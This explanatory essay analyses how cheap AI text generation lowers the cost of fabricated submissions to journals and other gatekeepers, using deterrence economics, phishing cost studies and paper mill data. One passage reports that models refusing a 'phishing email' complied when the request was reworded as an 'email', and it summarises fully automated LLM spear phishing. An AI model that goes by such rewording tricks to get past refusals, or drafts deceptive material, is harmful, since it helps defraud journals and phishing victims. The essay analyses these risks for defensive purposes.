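# How Cheap AI Generation Changes the Economics of Deceiving Journals, Funders and Other Gatekeepers

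## Gatekeepers and the effort that used to protect them

Gatekeepers are institutions that decide which submissions to accept, such as journals, research funders, conferences, preprint servers, fiction magazines and bug bounty programs, through which companies pay outsiders for reports of security flaws. Most of them set up their procedures when a plausible submission took days or weeks to produce. Generative AI can now produce one in minutes. *Law, Technology and Humans*, a small Australian journal, received 75% more submissions in the first six months of 2026 than in the whole of 2025. *Welcome to the ‘Slop-verse’. AI and Writing about Law and Technology* (Tranter, Creagh and Crawley, 2026), an editorial about the journal's own queue, attributes most of these manuscripts to overuse of large language models (LLMs). Many cited works that do not exist. The editors were desk-rejecting 96% of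 submissions, meaning they refused them without sending them to reviewers.

The journal charges neither authors nor readers, and academics edit and review submissions unpaid. Submitting one more manuscript takes an author almost no effort, but someone at the journal still has to open the file and read enough to reject it.

In return, a gatekeeper supplies a judgement that other people can rely on. In Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* (2026), a philosopher describes a journal's name as evidence about evidence, because readers with no time to assess an article themselves can take its appearance in a respected journal as a sign that several experts read it closely and thought it good. That reading takes hours of experts' time, which few gatekeepers pay for. Even at journals that belong to commercial publishers, reviewers are usually volunteers and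 editors often are. Belshaw (2026), in *What we talk about when we talk about LLM-assisted journal articles*, a commentary on a similar editorial from an education journal, sympathises with editors who do slow desk reviews for no pay. A journal's review capacity, meaning the number of careful reviews it can obtain in a given period, therefore depends mostly on goodwill, which does not increase with the number of submissions. Gatekeepers that issue open calls also have a duty to consider whatever comes in. The Chronicle of Higher Education's *AI Is Ruining Scholarship* (2026), an essay by a journal editor, points out that somebody must still read the machine-written submissions.

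### One manuscript, stage by stage

Submitting a manuscript to a journal is usually free. Editorial staff check that it is complete, with all its figures and declarations, and may run software that looks for copied text, so even a paper rejected without peer review takes up staff time. Tim Vines, a former managing editor who now runs a company selling data-sharing tools to journals, wrote on the academic publishing blog The Scholarly Kitchen that junk submissions tend to need more of this attention than good ones.

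An editor then reads the manuscript and either rejects it at the desk or looks for reviewers, typically two or three specialists in the subject. Several people may decline before enough agree. The reports come back weeks or months later, and the editor rejects the paper, accepts it or asks for changes. After acceptance, copyeditors prepare the text, and many open-access journals, which anyone can read for free, bill the author for an article processing charge (APC). If someone later finds fraud or a serious error, the journal can retract the paper by publishing a notice that withdraws it. By then other researchers may have cited it or built on it.

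At *Law, Technology and Humans*, AI-generated text caused trouble at nearly every one of these stages. The editors added checks before review. Some reviewers declined manuscripts because they saw too much AI text in them, and the editors could not use some of the reviews they received because those also looked machine-written. A few manuscripts passed review and failed only at copyediting, when the extent of the AI text became obvious. A bad manuscript that gets that far has taken the reviewers' time as well as the half hour or so an editor would have spent rejecting it at the desk.

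Verification cost is the effort, mostly expert time, that a gatekeeper needs to find out whether one submission is sound. Generation cost is the effort a submitter needs to produce one more plausible submission. Generation cost has fallen a great deal relative to verification cost, including at the revision stage. A request for major changes used to require weeks of further work, which tested whether the author could answer the reviewers. The Chronicle's essayist reports that editors have received complete revisions done in a single evening.

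Other gatekeepers run shorter or differently shaped versions of this process:

- A grant panel judges a plan, so there are no results to check. Its members score the idea and the applicant's record, then rank proposals against a fixed budget.
- A conference has one deadline, and a year's worth of papers needs reviews in the same few weeks, often from people who submitted papers of their own.
- A preprint server posts manuscripts before peer review. Volunteer or staff moderators check that a paper fits the subject and looks like research, without vouching that it is right.

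Preprint servers have the problem too, even though they check submissions only minimally. Gault (2026) reported for the news site 404 Media that moderators at arXiv, the largest preprint server, were struggling to keep up, and that arXiv had begun to limit how often people may submit.

### What the effort did

Gatekeepers rarely set out to use effort as a filter, but the difficulty of writing gave them one anyway. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *AI-Generated Text Is Overwhelming Institutions*, give the most general account of what happened when that difficulty went away. They argue that many institutions relied on writing and thinking being hard to keep volume down, and that the people who receive the writing cannot keep pace once machines produce it. Their examples are newspapers' letters pages, legislators' inboxes, courts, academic conferences, employers and the science fiction magazine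 Clarkesworld, which stopped taking submissions for a time in 2023. Some institutions stopped accepting submissions, and others used AI to sort what AI had produced, which Schneier and Sanders call an arms race. The essay relies on examples and does not measure the increase in volume at any of these institutions, so it cannot show that the increases are equally bad or have the same cause. The mechanism is plausible, though, and economists have studied it closely enough to say when it should hold.

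The effort of writing and submitting a paper limited volume, because a person can write only so many manuscripts a year, and discouraged people whose chances were poor. Vines gives the example of the fussy formatting rules that each journal imposed on first submissions decades ago. The rules had no scientific purpose, but following them took long enough that people with weak papers did not bother. The work was about the same for everyone, so it was worth doing only for those with a decent chance of acceptance.

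The burden of an attempt is everything a submitter gives up to try once: the effort and money spent producing the submission, any fee, the delay, the exposure of their identity, and the use of a slot where the gatekeeper sets a quota. At a free journal with no quota, producing the submission made up most of that burden. It deterred people before anyone checked anything, unlike the expected penalty, which is the chance of being caught and punished multiplied by the severity of the punishment.

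Effort also carried information. The standard account of how this works comes from the economist Michael Spence, whose *Job Market Signaling* (1973) asks how an employer who cannot see an applicant's ability can learn anything from what the applicant chooses to show. In his example, some workers are worth 1 to the employer and others 2. Reaching education level *y* costs a less productive worker *y* and a more productive worker *y*/2. The employer pays 2 to anyone who reaches a threshold *y\** and 1 to everyone else.

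- A less productive worker who reaches the threshold ends up with 2 − *y\**, which beats the 1 available for doing nothing only if *y\** is below 1.
- A more productive worker ends up with 2 − *y\**/2, which beats 1 as long as *y\** is below 2.

For any threshold between 1 and 2, only the more capable group gets the required education. The employer's belief that education marks the better worker is then correct, even though education in the example doesn't make anyone more productive. Spence's condition is that the signal must cost capable applicants less than it costs others. If it costs everyone the same, they all make the same choice and the employer learns nothing. He counted time as a cost along with money, and expected the reasoning to extend to admissions and loans.

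The same arithmetic shows how AI weakens writing as a signal. If a unit of education costs the two groups *a* and *b*, the threshold has to lie between 1/*a* and 1/*b*. If AI cut the effort of writing to a tenth for everybody, a gatekeeper could in principle restore the sorting by demanding ten times as much. But prose can look only so good, so gatekeepers cannot keep raising the standard for manuscripts. AI also probably helps weak writers more than strong ones, which brings *a* and *b* closer together. Once they are equal, no threshold can separate the two groups.

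The best evidence that this has happened comes from hiring. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied short written applications for coding jobs on Freelancer.com. They scored how closely each application fitted the job posting and used click data to measure how long the applicant had spent on it. Before LLMs came into wide use, tailoring an application one standard deviation more closely to the posting raised a worker's chance of being hired as much as cutting the bid by $26, when bids ran from $30 to $250. Employers had good reason to value tailoring, since it reflected effort and effort predicted finishing the job. After LLMs came into wide use, employers' willingness to pay for tailoring fell sharply. Among applications written with the platform's own AI tool, better-tailored ones had taken less effort, and tailoring no longer predicted whether the hired worker completed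 the job.

Galdin and Silbert then simulated the older market without written signals. In the simulation, employers hired workers in the top fifth of ability 19% less often and workers in the bottom fifth 14% more often. This is an extreme case because it assumes applications carry no information, and a job application contains much less than a manuscript. But one problem does carry over to manuscripts. Employers had little else to judge workers by, since reputation on the platform and other visible traits explained only about 3% of the variation in ability.

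*Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (2026) found that more complex prose went with better peer assessments among human-written manuscripts, but with worse ones among manuscripts written with an LLM's help. An editor who still takes sophisticated prose as a good sign will be misled by LLM-assisted manuscripts, which are becoming more common. The researchers expect editors to rely more on authors' reputations and universities, which would hurt unknown scientists with good work.

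Effort is still informative in some settings. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) covers reviewers of pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared software project. The most common reason reviewers gave for putting off a pull request was a vague or generic AI-written description (64.9%). They most valued a professional response to initial feedback (82.4%) and evidence of testing (81.2%). Answering a reviewer well is hard without understanding the change. But reviewers have to spend some time before they see that response, whereas the old signal of effort came with the submission.

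### Three streams in one queue

Editors and journalists often call all of this material "AI slop", but the term covers three different things, each with its own problems, if any.

Fabricated submissions are meant to deceive, either by reporting work that was never done or by hiding who did it. Daily Nous' *A Scene from the AI Flooding of Academic Journals* quotes Udo Schuklenk, an editor of the journal *Bioethics*, describing a batch of ten or more machine-generated papers that made little sense. He said the authors had free email accounts and often false university affiliations, and he suspected that somebody was testing the journal's detection. Paper mills, businesses that produce manuscripts and sell authorship or publication, were already supplying fabricated papers before LLMs.

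Marginal submissions are accurate but add almost nothing, so integrity checks cannot catch them. *Certification under Cheap Generation* (Bichler and Gopal, 2026) models journals as sellers of certificates and bases its analysis on the difference between flawed papers, including those with honest errors, and valid but insignificant ones. It cites a twelve-week experiment in which 35 laboratories deployed 936 AI agents, programs that carry out research tasks on their own, and got 936 studies with code and data. In blinded comparisons, these studies scored higher than recent human preprints on experimental rigour but lower on novelty and significance. A journal that received them would need someone to decide whether they matter, which is the part of review that takes the most effort. Anna Wexler, who edits a bioethics journal, sees a related weakness in essays and arguments. In Marketplace's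 *AI in academic journal submissions is hurting the credibility of research itself* (2026), she says AI gives articles a "sheen" while the underlying argument "isn't quite there".

Some honest work is also written with AI help. Schneier and Sanders point out that well-funded researchers could always hire people to improve their prose, and that many authors whose first language is not English had to pay a lot for this help. AI gives the same help to everyone, and they see nothing wrong with this if authors use it carefully and disclose it.

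Telling these streams apart by reading the prose is risky. Tranter and his co-editors are confident they can recognise LLM text, but they concede that its supposed tells are often marks of second-language English and that prejudice plays a part in their own rejections. Schneier and Sanders doubt that any editor or tool can keep making the distinction. The 96% rejection rate does not settle the disagreement, because nobody knows how many AI-assisted manuscripts passed unnoticed or how many of the rejected ones reported sound research.

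Disclosure rules do not cleanly separate deceptive from acceptable AI use either. In *Editors Should Reject Bad AI-Written Academic Articles Because They’re Bad*, Munger (2026) reports receiving three manuscripts to review in two months that he judged substantially AI-generated. All three journals required authors to declare AI use, but each declaration was missing or incomplete, and the editors told him they would not act on it. Some of these omissions are surely deceptive, but not all need be. Belshaw mentions an Oxford University Press study in which almost half of authors thought that disclosing AI use counted against them. Failing to declare a language edit also hides very little compared with signing an analysis that a model did alone, which hides who did the work. *Why journal editors should stop policing authorship* (Schuklenk, 2026) goes further and argues that editors should stop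 asking who or what wrote a manuscript.

Only fabricated submissions are fraud, but all three streams use the same review capacity, so an honest author's paper can be turned away without anyone having judged it. Turner (2026), in *Manuscript rejected for lack of reviewers*, reproduces a letter in which a journal rejected a paper by him and his collaborators without any reviewer having read it. The editors explained that submissions had risen dramatically and that reviewing capacity "has not been able to keep pace".

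It remains unclear which gatekeepers will stop being worth defending because checking the queue takes more effort than the resulting selection is worth to the people who rely on it. It is also unclear whether the effort of verification can fall as fast as the effort of generation has. Bichler and Gopal expect AI to increasingly take over checking for correctness and consistency. They think judging significance still needs accountable experts, and every marginal submission requires that judgement.

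## The fraudster's calculation

The number of fabricated submissions a gatekeeper receives depends on how many people think one is worth sending. Economists' standard way of analysing such a choice comes from Gary Becker. *Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1968) assumes that people commit an offence when they expect more from it than from spending the same time and resources on something else. Offenders, on this view, have much the same motives as everyone else but face different benefits and costs. Becker meant the analysis to cover tax evasion and other white-collar offences as well as burglary, so it extends easily to a fabricated manuscript or grant proposal.

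### When an attempt pays

Becker starts from the expected utility of an offence, meaning the satisfaction it brings on average. With *q* for the chance of conviction and *F* for the money equivalent of the punishment, it is

*qU*(*Y* − *F*) + (1 − *q*)*U*(*Y*)

where *Y* is the income from the offence and *U* turns income into satisfaction. For an offender who is neutral towards risk and cares only about the average outcome, this shrinks to *Y* − *qF*, the proceeds minus the average punishment.

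Becker's offender is sure of the proceeds. A submitter is not, because the gatekeeper may refuse, and every try uses something up. So let *p* be the chance of acceptance, *V* the value to the submitter of getting through, and *c* the price of an attempt, meaning the whole burden of trying once. The sure income *Y* becomes *pV* − *c*, and an attempt pays on average when

*pV* > *c* + *qF*

Dividing by *V* gives the break-even chance, the lowest chance of acceptance that makes an attempt worthwhile:

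*p\** = (*c* + *qF*) / *V*

*V* might be a cash bonus, a promotion or a degree, and paper mills' prices give a rough idea of its size. *F* has to include the loss of that reward if a retraction takes it away.

The figures in this table are illustrative. *V* is $2,000, and the table compares no penalty with an expected penalty of $50, such as a 1% chance of losing $5,000.

| Price of an attempt | Break-even chance, no penalty | Break-even chance, expected penalty of $50 |
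|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 50% | 52.5% |
| $200 | 10% | 12.5% |
| $15 | 0.75% | 3.25% |

If an accepted paper is worth $2,000 to a fraudster, spending $1,000 worth of time inventing a plausible study is worthwhile only if the chance of acceptance is at least 50%. If AI generation lowers the cost to $15, one acceptance in about 133 submissions is enough.

As *c* approaches zero, the break-even chance approaches *qF*/*V*. If nobody punishes failed attempts, this limit is zero, and any chance of acceptance makes trying worthwhile. A rejected submitter loses only *c*, so a gatekeeper that merely rejects bad submissions deters nobody once *c* is tiny. Only fees, penalties and the parts of *c* that AI doesn't reduce can still deter. Marginal submissions are harder to deter than fabricated ones because they break no rule, so *F* is zero and the cost of an attempt is the only deterrent.

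The right-hand column shows that penalties matter more as generation gets cheaper. The $50 expected penalty hardly affects someone spending $1,000, but it more than quadruples the break-even chance for someone spending $15. The calculation treats *p* and *q* as fixed, but a gatekeeper that reads less carefully as its queue grows will raise *p* and lower *q*.

### Trying again

An author whose manuscript fails at one journal can send it to another. If each of 20 journals independently has a 5% chance of accepting it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. With *V* at $2,000, that chance is worth roughly $1,280. Someone who spent $1,000 writing the manuscript and next to nothing on resubmitting it would profit on average, even though 5% is far below the 50% needed to break even on a single submission. Resubmission was therefore a weakness of the system before AI.

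The 64% figure holds only if the journals decide independently, and they probably don't, since a manuscript that looks wrong to one editor will often look wrong to the next. Suppose one fabricated manuscript in ten is convincing enough to have a 50% chance of acceptance at any journal, and the other nine have no chance. The average chance at a single journal is still 5%, but sending one manuscript to all 20 journals succeeds only about 10% of the time. The expected return is then $200, less than the $1,000 cost of writing the manuscript.

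Cheap generation gets around this. A fraudster who sends 20 different manuscripts to 20 journals again has a 64% chance of at least one acceptance, and can expect one on average. At $15 each, the batch costs $300, compared with $20,000 at the old price. Because the manuscripts are different, the fraudster can submit them all at once without breaking the usual rule that a paper may go to only one journal at a time. Sending a single paper to 20 journals in turn, with three weeks for each rejection, would take more than a year, and AI does not shorten editors' response times.

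Once each attempt is worth making, the formula sets no limit on how many a fraudster makes. In practice, the number is limited because a twentieth paper adds less to a CV than the first, and a name that appears too often attracts attention. A paper mill that spreads its output over many clients will reach those limits much later than one person will.

A fraudster can also choose where to submit. *Audit Games* (Blocki, Christin and colleagues, 2013) extends Becker's model to an auditor who can inspect only some targets and an adversary who learns the inspection pattern before choosing a target. The adversary weighs the chance of inspection at each target against the payoff there. A fraudster who knows which journals ask for raw data can reason the same way. The values of *p* and *q* that matter are those at the most attractive journal, so a single careful journal mostly protects itself and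 diverts attempts to other journals.

### Phishing and spam

Phishing, which uses deceptive emails to get people to click harmful links or give up passwords, provides detailed evidence of how AI changes the cost of deceiving people. In *Devising and Detecting Phishing*, Heiding, Schneier and colleagues (2023) sent 112 volunteers four types of email: ordinary phishing, emails written by GPT-4, emails written by hand to a set of expert rules for deception, and emails that combined GPT-4 with those rules. They then valued the attacker's time at $100 an hour and calculated how much each success would have to earn to cover the cost. This is the break-even formula with no penalty, solved for *V* instead of *p*.

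| Method | Preparation for 112 targets | Success rate used | Revenue needed per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary phishing email | 15 minutes | 19% | $1.17 |
| Expert rules, by hand | 590 minutes | 66% | $13.30 |
| GPT-4 alone | 5 minutes | 30% | $0.25 |
| GPT-4 with expert rules | 127 minutes | 43% | $4.40 |
| Full automation (projected) | 15 minutes | 66% | $0.34 |

Personalised attacks had been more expensive than mass mailing, but the projection put their cost almost as low. A year later, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues tested that projection in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024). They built a tool that searched the web for information about each target, wrote a profile, and composed and sent a tailored email. In a trial with 101 volunteers, 54% of recipients clicked the link in the fully automated emails, the same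 share as for emails written by human experts, compared with 12% for a generic scam. Researching and writing one such email by hand took about 34 minutes, while the tool did it for about four cents in model fees.

Their economic model put the average payoff of a successful attack at $136 and assumed, in its middle case, that 2.35% of clicks lead to one, which makes a click worth about $3.20. They assumed an expert spends half an hour on each email, which costs more than $17 at average US wages, so the attack would lose money even if everybody clicked. An automated email was assumed to take one minute and cost about 63 cents with fees included, so the attack breaks even at a click rate of roughly 20%. The observed rate was well over twice that. At Russian wages, the break-even rates are about 86% for expert emails and 4% for automated ones, because attackers whose other work pays less give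 up less income by trying.

Some of these numbers are uncertain. Each group had only about 25 people, the 2.35% comes from legitimate marketing, and the model leaves out punishment and the work of turning a click into money. Heiding and colleagues also estimated that building the tool would cost $16,120 in skilled labour. In the middle case, at Russian wages, an attacker would have to reach about 10,200 people to recover that cost. This fixed cost favours large operations, but a lone fabricator using an ordinary chatbot does not have to pay it.

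Writing a short email is also a much smaller job than producing a manuscript with data, figures and references, so these numbers can't be used to estimate the cost of a fabricated paper. But the reason the cost fell should apply to papers too. Nearly all the cost of a tailored deception was human time, which the model replaced with small fees. Research and writing also take up much of the time needed to fabricate a paper.

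Sending spam email cost almost nothing per message long before language models. In CCIED's *Spamalytics* project, security researchers infiltrated a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and tracked nearly half a billion of its spam messages. Kanich and colleagues report that 350 million emails advertising an online pharmacy led to 28 visits to the site's purchase page, or one per 12.5 million emails. If each of those visits earned the sender $100, an illustrative figure, the campaign would break even at a cost of $8 per million emails.

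Kanich and colleagues point out that a very low response rate need not mean low profit, though they did not observe the spammers' actual profits. *Value of spam* (2008), a blog post about the study, repeats an estimate of $3.5 million a year in revenue for the whole network and quotes the researchers' caution that margins may be thin enough to make spammers sensitive to how they run each campaign. If so, a small extra charge per message would end some campaigns. A fraudster who targets journals has far fewer targets than a spammer but much better odds with each one, and can therefore afford to spend far more per attempt.

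### What stays expensive

Other parts of a fraud have not become easier to the same extent. *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (Mai, Gausen and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, tested 14 language models on requests for help with romance scams, identity theft and the impersonation of company executives. On a six-point scale of usability, 88.5% of the responses scored two or below, meaning they were refusals or generic information. Models that developers had stripped of their safeguards gave more help. Mai and colleagues conclude that text models add little for fraudsters who make no serious effort to get around safeguards.

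That finding is probably less reassuring for journals than for banks. In the 2024 phishing study, most models refused to write a "phishing email" but complied when asked for an "email", because the two differ only in the sender's intention. A request to draft a methods section also looks the same whether or not anybody did the experiment, so refusals can stop few fabricated papers. In *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape*, Guo, Potter and colleagues (2025) found a similar contrast between AI-driven deception of people, which was already happening on a large scale in 2025, and AI-driven attacks on software, most of which were still confined to the laboratory.

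A fabricator's remaining costs lie mostly outside the text. A submitter needs a name and affiliation that will hold up in a search, an email address that an editor trusts, and something to send when a reviewer asks for raw data. A model can invent a table of patients but can't produce a hospital that will confirm it treated them. These requirements set a minimum for *c* only where a gatekeeper imposes them. Many do not, as the batch of nonsense papers at *Bioethics* showed.

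### Certainty, speed and severity

In the formula, doubling the chance of punishment has the same effect as doubling its size, since only the product *qF* counts. Research on crime suggests that the two effects are far from equal. In *Criminal Deterrence*, Chalfin and McCrary (2017) reviewed the economics literature, focusing on the previous twenty years. They found considerable evidence that crime responds to policing and to the availability of attractive legal jobs, but far less evidence that it responds to the severity of sentences. They call the overall evidence for deterrence "mixed". Durlauf and Nagin are more confident that deterrence works, but agree that most of the effect comes from the certainty of punishment and that harsher punishment adds little.

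Nagin, in *Deterrence*, narrows the claim further, arguing that the certainty of apprehension is what deters. Tyler (2024) ranks the speed of punishment behind its likelihood and ahead of its severity. That matters for journals because a retraction may come years after the paper has earned its author a promotion.

Becker knew that judges considered the certainty of punishment a stronger deterrent than its severity, but in his model this is true only if offenders enjoy risk. The explanation is simpler for submissions, because an author whose fabricated paper is caught in time suffers the penalty and also loses the prize. Detection therefore costs the author *pV* + *F* rather than *F*. If *pV* and *F* are both $100 and the chance of detection is 10%, doubling the penalty reduces the fraudster's average return by $10, while doubling the chance of detection reduces it by $20. The proportional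 difference is largest when formal penalties are mild, as they usually are in publishing.

Evidence about police and burglars may not apply well to editors and authors. An arrest has consequences of its own, but an editor who suspects fabrication will often just reject the paper, so the author loses only *c*, the cost of the attempt. Catching more fabricated papers lowers *p*, the chance of acceptance, which reduces the return on each attempt. But when attempts are almost free, better detection deters fraud much less than it would if getting caught led to a penalty such as a ban.

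### When readers do the checking

Becker's formula takes the chance of detection as given, but in practice it depends on other people, who have their own reasons to check or not. *The Economics of Scientific Misconduct* (Lacetera and Zirulia, 2011) models an author and a reader who each respond to what the other is likely to do. A scientist whose project has failed can give up or fake a success. The model assumes that faking takes no extra effort, which was a simplification in 2011 and has become more realistic since. Editors accept papers with a fixed probability and do not look for fraud. A reader can then spend effort checking a published paper, and any check reveals the truth. An author gains *B* from a publication that survives, and loses *g* if a reader exposes the fraud.

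If readers check a share *r* of papers, a faker expects (1 − *r*)*B* − *rg* from each published fake. When that is positive, every failed scientist fakes. When it is negative, none do, and readers no longer have a reason to spend time checking. So the game settles in between, where faking and giving up are equally attractive, at

*r* = *B* / (*B* + *g*)

Some fraud occurs in every equilibrium. If, for illustration, *B* is $2,000 and *g* is $6,000, readers check a quarter of papers. If exposing a fraud brings readers too little to justify the effort, nobody checks and every failed project becomes a fake submission.

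Several of the results conflict with common proposals for reform. Doubling the penalty in the example to $12,000 lowers the share of papers that readers check from 25% to 14%. The amount of fraud stays the same, because it depends on what checking costs and what readers gain from exposing a fake. With fewer papers checked, more of the fraud goes undetected. Stronger pressure to publish can reduce fraud, since it gives competitors more to gain from exposing each other. Random checks by editors eliminate fraud if they cover at least the share *B*/(*B* + *g*) of papers. A smaller programme can make things worse, because readers assume that somebody has already checked.

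These results assume that readers care enough to check. That is reasonable for a race between stem-cell laboratories, but not for a minor paper that hardly anybody opens. Lacetera and Zirulia themselves conclude that fraud in incremental research is less likely to come to light, so the known cases are a poor guide to the rest. Cheap AI generation can produce such papers in bulk.

The penalty *g* also depends on the submitter having a reputation to lose. For someone using an invented name, *g* is close to zero and *r* is effectively one, so the incentive to fake remains unless detection is certain. The harsher penalties that reformers often call for would have little effect on such a person.

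### Conscience and pressure

Many researchers could have faked results long before AI and did not. Lacetera and Zirulia cite a 2005 survey in which few scientists admitted to inventing data, although up to 10–15% admitted to practices such as omitting, without good reason, data that contradicted their theories. Becker's model allows for this, since a person's willingness to break the law is one of the variables that determine how many offences they commit. One can add conscience to the model as a further term *m*, so that an attempt is worthwhile only when *pV* exceeds *c* + *qF* + *m*. A fall in *c* will not lead people with a large *m* to start fabricating, but those with a small *m* can now do much more of it.

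Other people help to keep *m* large. Paternoster and Iovanni used data that followed the same people over time and found that the severity of punishment people expected had no effect on their later delinquency, while informal sources of control had the greatest effect. In research, those sources would be supervisors, co-authors and colleagues, who are also most likely to notice a fabrication and report it. Someone who produces a paper alone with a language model has fewer such people around, so AI may weaken this restraint as well as lowering *c*.

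Chalfin and McCrary's finding about legal work suggests that AI should draw some people away from fraud, because it makes honest papers easier to write too. Many of them would probably send marginal submissions instead.

Pressure on the fraudster raises *V*, the value of acceptance. With a 5% chance of acceptance and no penalty, an attempt that costs $1,000 is worthwhile only for someone who values acceptance at more than $20,000, perhaps because a degree or a promotion depends on it. If the attempt costs $15, it is worthwhile for anyone who values acceptance at more than $300. Fabricating a paper used to make sense mainly for people under heavy pressure, but it can now make sense for people who would merely like another line on a CV.

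## Paper mills as businesses

People who want another publication on their CV can also buy authorship from a paper mill. Mills have sold it for more than a decade, and they are easier to study than lone fabricators because they advertise their prices and leave traces in the journals they use. The earliest suspected mill paper that a journal later retracted was published in 2004, according to GIJN, a network of investigative journalists.

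Richardson, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *The entities enabling scientific fraud at scale*, distinguish paper mills, which produce manuscripts, from brokers, which get them into journals. Some businesses do both, and the researchers acknowledge that "paper mill" still has no settled meaning.

### From customer to manuscript

Mills find their customers on ordinary social media. In Retraction Watch's *Buying a first author slot* (2026), Reese Richardson of Northwestern University describes joining dozens of Facebook groups, WhatsApp chats and Telegram channels to track what sellers post. The earliest known customers were biomedical researchers in China who had to publish to graduate or win promotion. In a more recent survey of medical residents in southwest China, which Richardson and colleagues cite, 46.7% admitted to buying or selling papers, letting other people write papers, or writing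 them for others. The figure combines several practices, so it doesn't show how many residents had paid a mill.

The manuscripts used to come from human ghostwriters. *How criminal science publishing gangs damage the genesis of knowledge and technology* (Sabel and Seifert, 2021) describes scientists who sold this service to customers who urgently needed publications. To save time, writers reuse templates, keeping the sentences and changing the gene or the disease. In *A do-or-die moment for the scientific enterprise*, Richardson (2025) suspects that mills favour fields where this works well. He and his colleagues compared closely related areas of RNA biology and found similar correction rates, between 1.5% and 2.5% of papers, but retraction rates ran from about 0.1% for the gene-editing tool CRISPR-Cas9 to a peak of about 4% for long noncoding RNAs. The similar correction rates suggest that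 readers go back to the literature about equally often in each area, but they are a weak control because fraud investigators have paid special attention to some of these topics for years.

Mills also reuse images. Richardson and colleagues collected reports of duplicated images from PubPeer, a website where readers point out problems in published papers, and linked any two papers that shared an image. The resulting network had 2,213 papers, with 622 in the largest connected group. Papers that shared images tended to appear at about the same time and with the same publishers, as one would expect if mills produce papers in batches from a common stock of images. Journals had retracted only 34.1% of the papers in the network.

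The mill then sells places in the author list. Its customers hold real university posts, so a mill paper can pass a check on names and affiliations that would catch an invented identity. Anna Abalkina, a sociologist at the Free University of Berlin, studied more than 1,000 advertisements from one Russian site and matched at least 419 of them to papers later published in journals. More than 100 of those papers were in journals from established publishers, according to infoDOCKET's *Russian site peddles paper authorship in reputable journals* (2022).

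### Getting into a journal

Richardson thinks mills have relatively open routes into some journals, probably with the knowing help of editors. Publishers often say that mill papers are fakes that slipped past busy editors and reviewers, which Richardson considers only a partial explanation.

The best evidence comes from *PLOS ONE*, a large journal that names the editor who handled each paper. Richardson and colleagues examined 276,956 articles and 18,329 editors, looking for editors who had accepted more papers that were later retracted or criticised on PubPeer than chance would explain. They adjusted for differences between years and for the number of tests. They also looked for authors whose papers went unusually often to the flagged editors. They flagged 45 editors, 0.25% of the total. These 45 had handled 1.3% of all articles but 30.2% of the retracted ones, and 25 of them had written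 retracted *PLOS ONE* papers. One group, active between 2020 and 2023, sent most of their submissions to one another.

The journal had retracted 702 articles, so those percentages mean that about 6% of the papers the 45 had handled were retracted, compared with about 0.2% for everyone else. Part of the gap comes from the method, which used retractions to help identify the editors. The test also can't show why an editor accepted the papers. Authors can recommend editors, and Richardson and colleagues say that some of the people they flagged may belong to informal circles of colleagues with no commercial mill involved. Still, carelessness doesn't easily explain the group that handled each other's work. More than half of the articles it accepted have been retracted, with nearly identical notices citing concerns about authorship, competing interests and peer review.

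A similar analysis flagged 53 editors across ten Hindawi journals. Renee Hoch, head of publication ethics at PLOS, said in Retraction Watch's *Fighting coordinated publication fraud is like ‘emptying an overflowing bathtub’* (2025) that PLOS has since tightened its screening of papers, authors and editors, and that the problem affects the whole industry. Most journals don't publish the data that outsiders would need to run the same test.

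Reviewers can also help mills get papers published. *PLOS ONE* lets authors recommend editors, and many journals let them recommend reviewers. *Exploratory analysis of text duplication in peer-review reveals peer-review fraud* (2022) compared the wording of review reports and found a cluster of reviewer accounts that had written similar comments, which suggests that one organisation controlled them. Many authors had recommended these few accounts, so identifying one fake reviewer can expose several mill papers.

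A mill with a way into a journal can sell authorship with much less risk to the customer. In March 2024, a mill in Iraq advertised places on a paper about solar energy storage for $350 to $600, saying that the manuscript had passed the revision stage at a Springer Nature journal. Six months later, the journal published a paper with the exact title in the advertisement. Matching titles don't prove that anybody bought a place. In the break-even formula, such an advertisement implies a chance of acceptance close to one.

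### Moving to another journal

A compromised journal loses its appeal to a paper mill's customers when a database such as Scopus or Web of Science drops it, because many universities count only papers in journals that these databases cover.

Richardson and colleagues tracked how one business, the India-based Academic Research and Development Association (ARDA), adapted to this. ARDA's website lists the journals in which it can guarantee publication. Archived copies of the site show 14 journals in January 2018 and 86 in March 2024, with 188 different titles appearing over the whole period. Scopus covered 39 of the journals listed in 2020 and later dropped 13 of them (33%), compared with 0.5% of all the journals it covered. In May 2021 ARDA removed a group of dropped journals from its site and then added new ones.

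The researchers call this "journal hopping". They also downloaded the archives of five of the journals, more than 20,000 documents, and found that the share of articles outside a journal's stated subject ranged from 34% to 98.7%. One journal on HIV care had published an article about roasting hazelnuts. Any editor who read such a paper would have noticed the mismatch, so ARDA did not need convincing manuscripts to publish in these journals, and better AI-generated text would have helped it little.

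### What a place on a paper costs

*BuyTheBy* (Richardson, Hong and Abalkina, 2026), released in April 2026, is the first large set of paper mill prices. It collects 18,710 advertisements from seven businesses that operate in or serve India, Iraq, Uzbekistan, Latvia, Russia, Ukraine and Kazakhstan. Some of the businesses also sell places on textbooks and patents. The table gives the most recently advertised price for each place on an academic article, in US dollars.

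| Position in the author list | Places with a price | Median | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4,206 | $788 | $57 | $5,631 |
| Second | 4,376 | $676 | $54 | $5,068 |
| Third | 4,397 | $570 | $48 | $4,505 |
| Fourth | 2,995 | $560 | $42 | $3,379 |
| Fifth | 1,618 | $420 | $36 | $1,800 |

Richardson attributes much of the variation in price to customers' incomes. The mill in Russia charged the most, while the one in India charged less than $150 for each authorship place. A customer who pays $788 must expect the paper to be worth at least that much, so the prices set a lower limit on the reward the fraudster expects. But these are asking prices from a sample the researchers chose partly for convenience. The sample leaves out Iran and China, which Richardson calls "huge players", and doesn't show which places sold.

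The five medians add up to about $3,000 for a paper with five places sold. If all of the roughly 17,800 article places in the dataset had sold at their average prices, the seven businesses would have taken in about $13.4 million over the roughly six years of advertisements. That is modest compared with the tens of millions of dollars the industry reportedly earns each year, but these seven businesses are a small part of it.

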